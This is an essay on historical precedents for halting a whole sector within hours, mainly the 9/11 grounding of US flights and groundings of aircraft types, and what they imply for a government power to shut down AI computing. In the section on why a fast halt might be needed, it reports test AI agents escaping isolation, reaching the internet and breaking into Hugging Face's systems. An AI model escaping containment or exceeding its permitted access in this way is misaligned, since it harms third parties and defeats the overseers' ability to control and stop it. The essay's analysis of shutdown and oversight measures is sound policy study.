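# Precedents for governments halting an entire infrastructure sector within hours, and what they imply for AI computing

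## What a sector-wide halt is and what AI computing consists of

A sector-wide halt is an order or automatic rule that stops all operators of one kind of infrastructure, or all users of one type of equipment, at about the same time. On 11 September 2001, in the best-known example, the US Federal Aviation Administration told every civil aircraft over the United States to land. Governments have also shut banks and stock exchanges, grounded single types of airliner, switched off national internet access and cut the power to cryptocurrency mines. Some researchers and members of the US Congress argue that governments need a comparable power over the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). Whether such a power could work depends on what made the earlier halts possible and how closely AI computing resembles an airline network or a banking system.

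A sector-wide halt differs from a slow ban, a product recall and an accidental outage. Under a slow ban, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, producers have years to find substitutes. A recall concerns one manufacturer's goods, and owners often keep using them until the repair. Grounding an aircraft type resembles a recall, but it counts as a halt because every airline has to stop flying the aircraft at once. An accidental outage can paralyse a sector as quickly as a halt, but nobody orders it. It can therefore show what harm a stoppage causes, but very little about who could order one.

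### When a halt is decidable and enforceable

A halt is decidable if an identifiable person could order it, or a rule could trigger it, in time and on the evidence then available. It is enforceable if the order reaches the operators, they obey it, and others can see that they obey.

The red button beside an escalator is a simple example of both properties. Anyone who sees a person caught in the steps may press it, without expertise or permission, and the steps then stop in plain view. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, starts with this button. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. Anyone there could have stopped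 the escalator, but no particular person was responsible for doing so. A needless stop is also a mistake, because it can throw riders off balance.

Perez also used two language models to classify some 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring was mostly legal, because someone could have intervened but no one had clear authority to do so. Cases involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical means. The database covers only reported harms, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about AI use in general, but the split suggests that a halt can fail for lack of either authority or technical means alone.

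Nine questions make one halt comparable with another:

- Who could order it?
- What event, measurement or finding triggered it?
- Which law gave the power, and did that law exist before the emergency (a "standing authority")?
- Through what channel did the order travel?
- How many operators had to receive it?
- How could anyone see that they complied?
- What leaked, meaning what carried on through exemption, evasion or a move abroad?
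- What did the halt cost?
- How did it end, and what did operators have to show or do before restarting?

The number of operators matters because a halt is easier to carry out when there is a chokepoint, meaning a few places or firms through which the whole activity must pass. Cost and restart matter because officials will hesitate to order a halt they expect to be ruinous or open-ended. Perez finds that existing AI rules almost entirely omit the restart.

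### Chips, data centres and the firms that rent them out

An AI model produces its output using weights, which are billions of numbers that it learns from examples during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in further rounds that require less computing. Inference is the use of the finished model, and it happens every time someone asks the model a question or sets it a task. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

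The chips sit in racks, tall cabinets that hold many processors close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by a research group that tracks the industry, describes a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia as a little over two metres tall, holding 72 graphics processing units (GPUs) and drawing more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Racks in other data centres commonly draw a tenth of that. Air cannot carry away so much heat, so operators pump liquid past the chips and place large cooling units outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, which makes such a site hard to hide. Cutting a site's grid connection may not shut it down, because many sites also have their own gas-fired power plants and keep diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one data centre serving the AI developer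 Anthropic include 238 diesel generators.

The biggest sites use as much electricity as a city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026), updated in November, lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from visible cooling equipment and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By its count, 13 large sites in the United States held only about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025.

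The firm that develops a model often does not own the chips that run it. Some developers build their own data centres, and others rent from cloud companies, which sell computing by the hour or under long contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon's cloud division also sells Anthropic's Claude models to its business customers. One data centre may serve many users at once, and outsiders often cannot tell whose work is running inside.

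### Stopping a model, a company or a building

Because ownership is layered in this way, an order to "stop the AI" could mean quite different things.

The narrowest kind of halt stops specific models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two named models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when a company serves a model over the internet, the weights never leave its servers. The company can therefore cut off access immediately and restore it later. Such an order cannot stop a model whose developer has published the weights, because anyone with enough chips can run a copy and no single operator can receive the order.

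An order to stop a company would cover all its models and training runs. It would probably have to reach the company's business partners too. For example, a government that wanted Claude offline everywhere would need Amazon to stop serving it, or Anthropic to make Amazon stop.

Closing a building is the crudest of these measures and the easiest to observe. It halts every job inside, including those of customers who have nothing to do with the danger. It may also achieve little on its own, because a developer with a copy of the weights file elsewhere can restart the model at another site.

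Perez adds a further place to intervene for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the account's password does the sending. Someone can therefore stop the agent by revoking the password or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. All such measures are limited because activity may have spread beyond the component being stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, which may involve several systems and organisations and outputs that people have already acted on.

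Whether a halt covers training or inference also matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats these as separate capacities. Limits on training can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but once one exists, a government has to control inference. Losing a few hours makes little difference to a three-month training run, whereas users notice an interruption of inference immediately.

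A halt in any of these senses is temporary. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a legal paper on hypothetical rights for AI systems, distinguishes an off-switch, which reversibly suspends a system and preserves its weights and current state, from a kill switch, which permanently deletes them. Politicians and journalists mostly use "kill switch" for both.

### Why some writers want a halt within hours

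Legislation and lawsuits take months or years. That may be too slow for AI, because AI may improve quickly and a running system may act quickly.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the first part of the argument. Its co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AI systems already do much of the research that produces their successors. In March 2026, AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on their own, with only broad human oversight, and by August they did 26%. Better systems do more research, which produces better systems, and at some point this loop might compress years of progress into months or less.

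Whether progress would accelerate depends largely on what economists call *r*, the returns to research effort. Each advance enlarges the automated workforce, but the next one takes more research because good ideas get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. They conclude that governments must prepare their measures beforehand, because ordinary policymaking could not keep up.

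They acknowledge that the data behind *r* are thin, that experiments may need more computing power than is available, that some tasks may be hard to automate, and that training runs can take three months or more. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off the loop. Even on their numbers, the relevant timescale is weeks. That supports having the law and the machinery ready in advance, but it does not by itself show that a government must be able to stop everything within hours.

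That stronger demand rests on what a system might do once it is running. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, under test and supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu, cites the episode in arguing for a shutdown power. The incident shows that software can do damage faster than any court could respond. But part of the delay came from having to find out whose agents they were, and a legal power to halt them would have been of limited use until someone knew where to send the order.

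Other writers doubt that AI will move so fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their usual opponents at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that arguments about what AI cannot do will then no longer matter.

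*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) raises a more specific doubt. Luuk models discovery as a search through hypotheses. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share *q* of the hypotheses is worth testing, its chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)*q*. An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times faster than one with β = 0.1, however small *q* becomes. Each test also takes a fixed time, whichever agent runs it. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were fast.

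The simulation illustrates the point but does not prove it, because the model assumes a fixed testing time. Luuk also concedes that the constraint applies much less to purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, so this objection is stronger against sudden breakthroughs in fields such as biology than against AI systems that rapidly improve AI.

### The "off switch" proposal

The fullest proposal for preparing a halt in advance comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide on demand an "Off Switch". Building this capacity would not commit anyone to using it. They want an eventual moratorium that might last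 decades, but they argue that people who reject that goal should still want the option, for instance to stop terrorists from misusing AI.

The switch would have levels, each halting different activities for different lengths of time. Barnett and Scher describe three stages: an emergency response to an immediate danger, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium of years or longer. Only the emergency response resembles grounding aircraft or closing an exchange. In a companion paper with Abecassis, they call an emergency shutdown relatively straightforward while the AI remains inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could stop it once it has spread to personal computers. The last resorts they list for study include switching off parts of the electrical grid.

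Barnett and Scher admit that there is no perfect historical analogy. The precedents they name, the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, are slow bans, and they think the technologies involved often had only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be very useful until the point where it must stop. They also accept that a government could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends. They propose shared international control in response, but still rate the risk of a harmful political lock-in under their plan as medium.

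People outside MIRI also support preparing early. On the podcast episode *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI urge governments to build institutional capacity now because the risks are so uncertain. Two US congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Barnett and Scher leave several questions about the design open, including who in the US government should hold the switch, how many false alarms would be tolerable, and whether a president would have the legal power to halt AI development tomorrow.

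## The grounding of all US civil flights on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers took over four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped every civil departure in the country and then ordered about 4,500 aircraft already in the air to land. US airspace was clear of civil flights just over three hours after the first regional order.

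### The sequence of orders

Controllers worked in regional centres, each in charge of a large block of airspace, while a national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, managed the traffic between them. The halt began in the regions and spread. Most of the times below come from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre) adds later times from FAA files in the National Archives, and several of the written orders come from the trade newspaper AIN (2007).

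| Time (Eastern) | Event or order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9:03 | A second airliner hits the World Trade Center | 9/11 Commission |
| 9:05 | New York Center closes its airspace to take-offs, landings and through traffic | 9/11 Commission |
| 9:08 | New York Center tells aircraft already in its airspace, in writing, to leave | AIN |
| 9:25 | The Command Center bans civil departures nationwide | 9/11 Commission |
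| 9:29 | The FAA puts the national ban in writing (Advisory 031) | AIN |
| 9:37 | A third airliner hits the Pentagon | 9/11 Commission |
| 9:42 | The Command Center orders every aircraft to land at the nearest airport | 9/11 Commission |
| 10:39 | A notice to pilots closes all US civil airports | AIN |
| 11:06 | Advisory 036 suspends operations throughout national airspace | Dwyre |
| 12:16 | The airspace is clear of commercial and private flights | Dwyre |

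The early steps were ground stops, a routine tool that holds aircraft at the airport but does not affect those already in the air. A caption in a NASA animation of the day's traffic data dates the New York stop to 9:06. Snopes' *Does This Video Show US Air Traffic on Sept. 11, 2001?* (2019) confirms that the animation is genuine. The New York stop also covered flights waiting to leave the Boston, Washington and Cleveland regions for New York.

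Accounts differ on who ordered the national ban on takeoffs, and when. The Commission found that a Command Center manager asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a ban, and that the Command Center went ahead at 9:25 while executives were still discussing it. According to AIN, Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, gave a spoken order at 9:26, after one from Norman Mineta, the Secretary of Transportation. Ben Sliney, who was running operations at the Command Center, later told Audacy that he gave the order when the second plane struck, some twenty minutes earlier. The Commission had recordings and logs from that morning as well as interviews, so 9:25 is the best-supported time. Mineta's department at first told reporters that he had grounded all airborne traffic at 9:25, conflating the ban on takeoffs with the later order to land.

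The time of the last landing is also uncertain. FAA files and sworn testimony support the official time of 12:16 p.m., and the NASA animation shows a nearly empty sky by noon. However, AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) reported that the last airliner over the continental United States landed at 2:07 p.m. A follow-up article gave the FAA's figure as 2:16 p.m., but this looks like a misprint for 12:16, because 2:07 is described as the later time in the same sentence. A few stragglers may have landed after 12:16.

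### Who ordered the planes down

For months the public credited Mineta with the landing order. A *Washington Post* series described him shouting over the telephone at Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, to bring the planes down regardless of what the pilots preferred. Mineta claimed the decision again at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003), where he said he gave his "final order" at about 9:45. According to *Sliney and Mineta* (2023), Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, also took some credit, writing that he had prompted the order by asking Garvey how long it would take to land all the planes.

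Green (2002), in *How Bob Woodward made Norman Mineta a false hero*, disputed the popular version. Drawing on FAA insiders and the *Post*'s own aviation reporter, he wrote that regional officials acted first, that the Command Center and headquarters agreed to extend their decision to the whole country, and that the FAA told Mineta afterwards. By Green's account, Mineta then took a passing remark about letting flights continue to mean that the FAA was undecided, and issued an order that controllers were already carrying out. Green also wrote that Belger grounded flights fifteen minutes before Mineta knew of the attacks. That cannot be right, because Mineta testified that his staff told him of the first crash soon after it happened and that he watched the second.

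The 9/11 Commission (2004) concluded that the order came from Sliney. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney told all FAA facilities to have every aircraft land. Belger, who could have claimed the decision himself, testified to the Commission that the Command Center had the authority to make it, and that people at the Transportation Department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time. Mineta may well have given an order at 9:45, but planes were already landing by then.

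Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager, although he had started in air traffic control in 1964. He testified that he believed he had the authority because his job was to keep the airspace system safe and efficient. Ground stops already covered Boston, New York and most of the East Coast, and he saw the national ground stop as the same measure on a larger scale. The order to land went further, and he attributed it to the supervisors and specialists around him, who were looking for something more to do when the Pentagon was hit. Nobody criticised him directly for either decision.

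Other decisions that morning went badly, largely because of who had to make them. Sliney understood his job to include ordering 4,500 aircraft to land, but a request for one pair of fighters had to go to more senior people, who were hard to find. At about 9:36 Cleveland Center, which was tracking the fourth hijacked plane, United 93, asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighter jets. The Command Center replied that people well above them in the chain of command had to decide. Thirteen minutes later the Command Center raised the matter with headquarters, where an official answered that everybody had just left the room. United 93 crashed at 10:03, and headquarters never made the request. Boston Center had also asked the Command Center to warn all cockpits about intruders, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone did so, and Sliney testified that the message never reached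 him.

The landing order also required less information, because nobody had to know which aircraft were dangerous before giving it. Controllers believed for a time that American 11, which had hit the first tower, was still flying towards Washington, and they wrongly suspected that hijackers had taken Delta 1989. Such errors sent fighters in the wrong direction but did no comparable harm to the landing order. Mineta described his own reasoning in similar terms, saying that one crash is an accident, two are a pattern and three are a programme.

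The halt came too late for the four hijacked planes. The last of them took off at 8:42, and hijackers seized it at about 9:28, three minutes after the ban on departures and fourteen minutes before the order to land. The halt might have prevented further attacks, but Mineta told the Commission that the evidence for any was "speculative at best". The case is therefore much stronger evidence that a government can stop a sector quickly than that doing so averted harm.

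### How the order reached every aircraft

The Command Center passed Sliney's order to the regional centres, which passed it to their controllers, and each controller radioed the aircraft on his or her screen. Sliney therefore did not have to contact thousands of pilots or dozens of airlines himself. The FAA had about 17,500 controllers. Airlines also repeated the order to their crews over ACARS, a system for sending text messages to cockpits.

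Much of this network was already open when it was needed to halt flights. The Command Center had set up a conference call between the Boston, New York and Cleveland centres soon after learning of the first hijacking, and it later kept an open line to headquarters. *Looking Back on 9/11*, by the FAA's historian, Kraus, describes another conference line that joined the FAA to the airlines, other agencies and the White House. The links to the military were much worse. Belger testified that he had assumed the Pentagon's command centre was listening to the FAA's hijacking call, as it had in dozens of earlier hijackings, and learned later that morning that it was not.

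Radar then showed controllers whether pilots were obeying. An aircraft is easy to follow when it is using its transponder, a device that broadcasts its identity and altitude, and it usually returns a plain radar echo even with the transponder off. But after the hijackers of American 77 switched off its transponder, the plane flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without any controller noticing it, partly because of poor radar coverage and partly because of how the software processed the echoes. Ordinary airliners, however, had no reason to hide, and clearing the sky made a hidden aircraft easier to find because there was less other traffic.

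Everyone involved already knew how to stop flights safely. Pilots land on every flight, the country had more than 15,000 airports, and every plane would have had to land for fuel within hours, so the order mostly brought forward landings that crews would have made anyway. According to AIN, most airliners went to the first suitable airport, which was usually their destination, so compliance was looser than "nearest airport" suggests. Southwest Airlines diverted only three aircraft, whereas Continental diverted a hundred. The main physical limit was parking, as gates at large airports filled within minutes and later arrivals lined up on the taxiways.

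Mineta testified that controllers directed 700 flights to land within minutes and another 2,800 over the next fifty minutes, which would put more than three-quarters of the traffic on the ground in about an hour. Belger calculated that an aircraft landed roughly every two seconds over the whole period. Conditions were unusually favourable. Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* notes that Tuesday was one of the two quietest days of the week, that an economic slowdown had already thinned the schedules, and that the weather in the crowded north-east was clear. Landing the flights would have been harder on a summer evening with thunderstorms.

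### SCATANA, the plan nobody used

The FAA's general power over US airspace dates from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The government also had a plan for clearing the airspace in a war, called Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids, or SCATANA. The Department of Defense's *Plan for the Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids* (1980) cites as its legal basis the 1958 Act, communications and national security statutes, and an executive order. The trigger in North America was an "air defense emergency", meaning that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles was probable, imminent or under way.

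Under the plan, the decision belonged to the military. A regional commander at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, would direct the FAA's centres to ground or divert traffic. The centres might also have to switch off the radio beacons that pilots used to navigate, so that enemy bombers could not follow them. A list of eight priorities determined who could still fly. A separate set of rules, Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT), covered less serious emergencies. To avoid confusion, each centre was to take direction from only one military authority. Under ESCAT, a commander short of time could act first and notify Washington afterwards.

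Some writers thought the FAA had followed this plan in 2001. AIN's first report said officials had launched the plan's key procedures without invoking it by name. The Register's *Did US air emergency procedure aid suicide hijackers?* (2001) guessed that the government had declared an air defence emergency but had left the navigation beacons on because switching them off would have caused accidents.

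Later evidence, however, suggests that SCATANA was not implemented. *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* (Scott, 2002) quotes a NORAD directive stating that "Scatana is not implemented", although officers would use its priority codes to approve flights. Mineta testified that officials had only considered an emergency system of traffic control. A civilian gave the order to land, whereas under SCATANA a military commander would have given it. The FAA later had to retrieve the plan from its own archives, and AIN judged that FAA officials had probably not known it existed. CNN (2002) reported that there was no procedure for such a shutdown. The Commission called the response "improvised", and Belger accepted that description.

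The halt was therefore improvised, but it relied on familiar methods. Sliney and his colleagues extended ground stops, which they used every day, and then asked pilots to land, which was routine. These working habits mattered more than the standing plan, which was written for Soviet bombers and became useful only afterwards, when officials had to decide who could fly.

### Earlier groundings, and a false alarm

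The United States had grounded all civil aircraft three times before 2001, for Operation Sky Shield, a series of NORAD exercises in which American, Canadian and British bombers simulated a Soviet attack. According to AIN, the first grounding lasted six hours, from 2 a.m. on 10 September 1960. The second and largest lasted twelve hours, from 1 p.m. on 14 October 1961. The third, planned for five and a half hours, took place on 2 September 1962.

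The 1961 exercise cancelled 2,900 commercial flights and affected 125,000 passengers. Air & Space's *The Day Nobody Flew* describes the groundings as voluntary, but AIN found an order in the Code of Federal Regulations that required civil pilots to be on the ground or outside the exercise area. The airlines co-operated. They had more than two months' notice and used the time to make repairs and hold open days, and 40,000 people toured parked airliners at New York's main airport.

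An exercise with two months' notice shows that a country can do without air travel for half a day, but not that controllers could clear a busy sky without warning. Only the 1962 exercise tried that, with hundreds of Air Force training jets flying airline schedules so that controllers could practise landing them as if under attack. According to Air & Space, controllers soon stopped rehearsing the procedure, and nobody remembered it by 2001. The SCATANA plan did call for periodic tests and a review every two years.

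SCATANA nearly came into real use once. On 9 November 1979, a computer tape meant for simulations fed false reports of an attack into NORAD's system, and FAA controllers in one region prepared to ground all civil aircraft. Staff found the mistake within six minutes and withdrew the order. Bad data could evidently trigger preparations under the plan, and someone prevented a needless grounding by checking the warning before controllers had finished preparing.

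### Exemptions, diversions and evasion

The halt always had exceptions. Military, police, medical and firefighting aircraft could fly, as could evacuation flights from the Gulf coast when a tropical storm approached. An exempt flight received its own transponder code only after the Command Center had its route, its purpose, and the name and social security number of everyone on board.

For about three days, a small office of Air Force reservists and FAA specialists beside the Command Center handled all other requests to fly. According to Scott, they checked who was asking and then sought approval from NORAD and the Pentagon. Crash investigators needed to reach the wreckage, and oil companies wanted helicopters to collect workers from rigs. The Treasury asked for 200 flights to distribute about $25 billion in cash to financial institutions, in a week when the stock exchanges were also closed.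 The office needed 15 to 20 people around the clock. Much of the work of the halt therefore came after the planes had landed, in judging which flights were essential.

The United States relied on Canada to clear its airspace safely. Airliners over the Atlantic and Pacific were heading for airports that had just closed, and some no longer had the fuel to turn back. If Canada had refused them, the US order to keep foreign flights out would have put their passengers in danger. AIN's early count was 120 flights diverted to Canada, about 70 of them to the east coast. Canadian controllers took these in, landed their own domestic traffic and then closed their airspace too. Gander, a small town in Newfoundland, received several transatlantic flights, and two Korean Air jets short of fuel landed under fighter escort at Whitehorse in the Yukon. Other airlines called flights home, including seven by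 Air France.

Few aircraft broke the ban, and most of those were light aircraft. Pilots of small planes can fly by sight from airfields without a control tower, and officials admitted that they could hardly prevent such take-offs. On 12 September two F-16 fighters escorted a single-engined Cessna to the ground in West Virginia, and there were unconfirmed reports of at least a dozen similar cases. Once the FAA began to allow a few flights, some private operators gave fake call signs to pass as permitted ones, and the FAA threatened them with interception. Airlines had far less opportunity to cheat because they flew large aircraft on published schedules, and they also had licences to lose.

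### Reopening the airspace

Landing every flight took a morning, but reopening took more than a week. When regulators ground a single aircraft type, they can wait for the manufacturer to fix a known fault. In September 2001 the danger was that another hijacker might board a plane, and no repair could rule that out. The government therefore made airports meet eleven security requirements before airlines could use them.

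AIN (2007) contains a day-by-day log of what followed. On 12 September the FAA let diverted airliners complete their journeys and allowed airlines to reposition empty planes and crews. Each airport had to report its compliance to the local FAA traffic manager, who passed the report to the Command Center. Commercial flights could resume from qualifying airports at 11 a.m. on 13 September. The first list had 52 airports, and three hours later it had at least 200. By 4:30 p.m., 250 commercial aircraft were in the air.

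The checks could be quick because the requirements were standard and the airports did the reporting. But the checks did not remove all doubt. Northwest Airlines suspended its flights again that evening after security scares, and police detained a dozen suspects at New York airports.

Private flying returned more slowly and less predictably. Mineta announced that it could resume with the airlines on 13 September, then reversed himself the same morning after the FBI and CIA objected. Crop-dusting planes resumed flying, stopped again on 16 September after warnings that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals, and resumed two days later. Reagan National Airport, near the Pentagon, was still closed after a week. AIN wrote that the order of reopening seemed arbitrary to some people waiting to fly. Unlike the order to land, which applied to everyone, each step of the reopening required someone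 to judge which kinds of flying were safe.

### What it cost

Before the attacks, a typical weekday had 40,000 flights and 1.6 million passengers. A week after the attacks, only 60% of commercial flights had resumed. Midway Airlines, already in bankruptcy protection, closed within twelve hours and laid off its remaining 1,700 employees. Continental announced 12,000 job losses and US Airways 11,000.

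The halt caused only part of this damage. Passengers were afraid to fly and new security checks slowed travel, so airlines would have lost a great deal of money even if Sliney had let every flight continue. Two days after the attacks, members of the House of Representatives introduced a $15 billion rescue bill. Later that month, Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which offered $5 billion in direct payments and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The Act expressly compensated airlines for losses caused by the federal ground stop, which they had obeyed before any compensation was promised.

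### ESCAT and the 2023 ground stop

Officials who had watched the airlines struggle wanted an alternative to a full shutdown. A revised ESCAT plan replaced SCATANA. *NORAD, FAA, TSA update emergency preparedness plan* (Braymen, 2007) describes a later update. The measures now range from special radio procedures, through a ban on departures from one airport, to clearing the airspace, and a NORAD officer called a full shutdown "an absolute last resort". He added that a partial order helps to identify a threat, because the aircraft that ignore an order to leave an area are probably the ones to worry about. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the plan to all airspace under FAA control, and CustomsMobile, an online collection of federal rules, still listed the regulation in February 2026.

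The FAA has since used graded cuts for a different reason. In November 2025, when controllers were working without pay during a government shutdown, the agency ordered airlines to reduce traffic by 4% and planned to raise the cut to 10% (AIN, 2025).

Communication also improved after 2001. The FAA gained direct lines to NORAD and a permanent conference call, now known as the Domestic Events Network, on which agencies share information as events unfold. Authority became less clear in some respects, because a new body, the Transportation Security Administration, took over security decisions that had belonged to the head of the FAA. Sliney gave the Commission an example from 2004, when he was managing traffic around New York. An unidentified aircraft, later found to be on a photography flight, was approaching the city. NORAD asked Sliney whether he was requesting military action, and he did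 not know whether he could. The agencies on the call took several minutes to agree that he had that power, and by then the aircraft had flown past Manhattan.

The next nationwide stop followed a computer failure rather than an attack. Late on 10 January 2023, the system that distributes safety notices to pilots failed. Pilots must check these notices for hazards such as closed runways before every flight, so the FAA halted departures across the country the next morning. Snopes found no other nationwide grounding since 2001. It quotes Michael McCormick, a former FAA official, who called the event "unheard of". McCormick was head of New York Center on the day of the attacks, according to ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen* (2002), which interviewed him.

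In 2023 the FAA only had to keep aircraft at their gates. Flights already in the air could continue to their destinations, and nobody had to rescreen passengers or certify airports. Departures could restart once the notice system worked, and they resumed the same morning. Even this milder stop had caused more than 1,000 cancellations and 6,000 delays by 11 a.m.

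## Grounding one aircraft type across many airlines

Grounding an aircraft type often affects many countries and may last for months, unlike the halt of 11 September 2001. Regulators ground a type when they suspect a fault in its design or maintenance, because other aircraft of the same model could fail in the same way. The decision is technically harder than clearing the sky, since regulators have to judge from one accident whether aircraft that have not crashed are at risk. It is legally easier, because they already have the power before the emergency and are used to exercising it.

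### Permission to fly

To carry passengers, an airliner needs both a type certificate, which covers the design and belongs to the manufacturer, and an airworthiness certificate, which covers the individual aircraft. A regulator can therefore stop a fleet without seizing aircraft or blocking runways. It withdraws or restricts the permission to fly, and an airline that flies anyway breaks the law.

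The FAA has used three legal tools to ground an aircraft type across many airlines. One is suspending the type certificate, as it did with the DC-10 in 1979. According to the federal appeals court ruling *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (D.C. Circuit, 1981), the suspension also ended the airworthiness certificate of every DC-10 registered in the United States.

The usual tool is an airworthiness directive, which requires the owners of a named model to make specified inspections or repairs by a deadline. If the deadline is "before further flight", the aircraft may not carry passengers until mechanics have done the work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also issues directives, and its *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) states the European rule that nobody may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive requires.

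An emergency order of prohibition bans airlines from flying an aircraft model but does not specify a repair. The FAA chose this type of order for the Boeing 737 MAX, when nobody yet knew what the repair would be. Its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) took effect immediately under a statute for safety emergencies.

Directives can be almost as fast. A US agency ordinarily has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before the rule binds anyone, but it may skip that step for "good cause". In an emergency, the FAA sends the directive to every known US owner and operator, and the directive binds each of them on receipt. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the agency sent one such directive on 14 November 2025. The published version took effect on 1 December for anyone the FAA had missed, and the public could comment until 8 January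 2026.

The airlines that receive a grounding order are usually few and easy to find. Only eight US airlines flew the DC-10 in 1979. Outsiders can also check whether airlines obey, because airliners are visible on public tracking sites. When the US government announced the MAX grounding, a map on one such site showed about three dozen of the aircraft in the air (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The FAA let them finish their journeys.

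The table compares four groundings. The fleet counts for the DC-10 and the MAX come from The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*, the MD-11 count from the FAA, and the A320 count from Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025).

| Aircraft | Trigger | Time from accident to order | Aircraft affected | Length |
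|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, June 1979 | An engine tore off at Chicago, and inspectors then found cracks in other aircraft | 12 days | 138 in the US, 274 worldwide | 37 days |
| 737 MAX, March 2019 | A second crash within five months | 1 day in China, 3 in the US | 387 worldwide | 20 months in the US |
| MD-11, November 2025 | An engine tore off at Louisville | 4 days | 167 in the US, including related models added six days later | 6 months |
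| A320 family, November 2025 | A JetBlue flight suddenly lost height | 29 days | About 6,000 worldwide | A few hours for most aircraft, and nearly all fixed within 3 days |

### The DC-10 and twelve days of half-measures

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. The breaking pylon severed hydraulic and electrical lines, part of the left wing lost lift, and warning systems that might have alerted the pilots stopped working. The crash killed 273 people.

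The FAA first tried narrower measures. On 28 May it ordered pylon inspections. Inspectors found cracks, so the next day the FAA grounded US DC-10s until they had passed a more thorough check. Investigators then found that some mechanics had saved time by removing the engine and pylon in one piece with a forklift, against the manufacturer's advice. A slip of a fraction of an inch could crack the mounting. On 4 June the FAA ordered new inspections only for aircraft serviced this way.

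A passengers' association had meanwhile gone to court to have every DC-10 grounded. One judge deferred to the FAA, but another, Aubrey Robinson, ruled against the agency. He argued that passengers could suffer irreparable harm while "all the airlines lose is money", according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. He postponed his order for a day so that the FAA could make its case.

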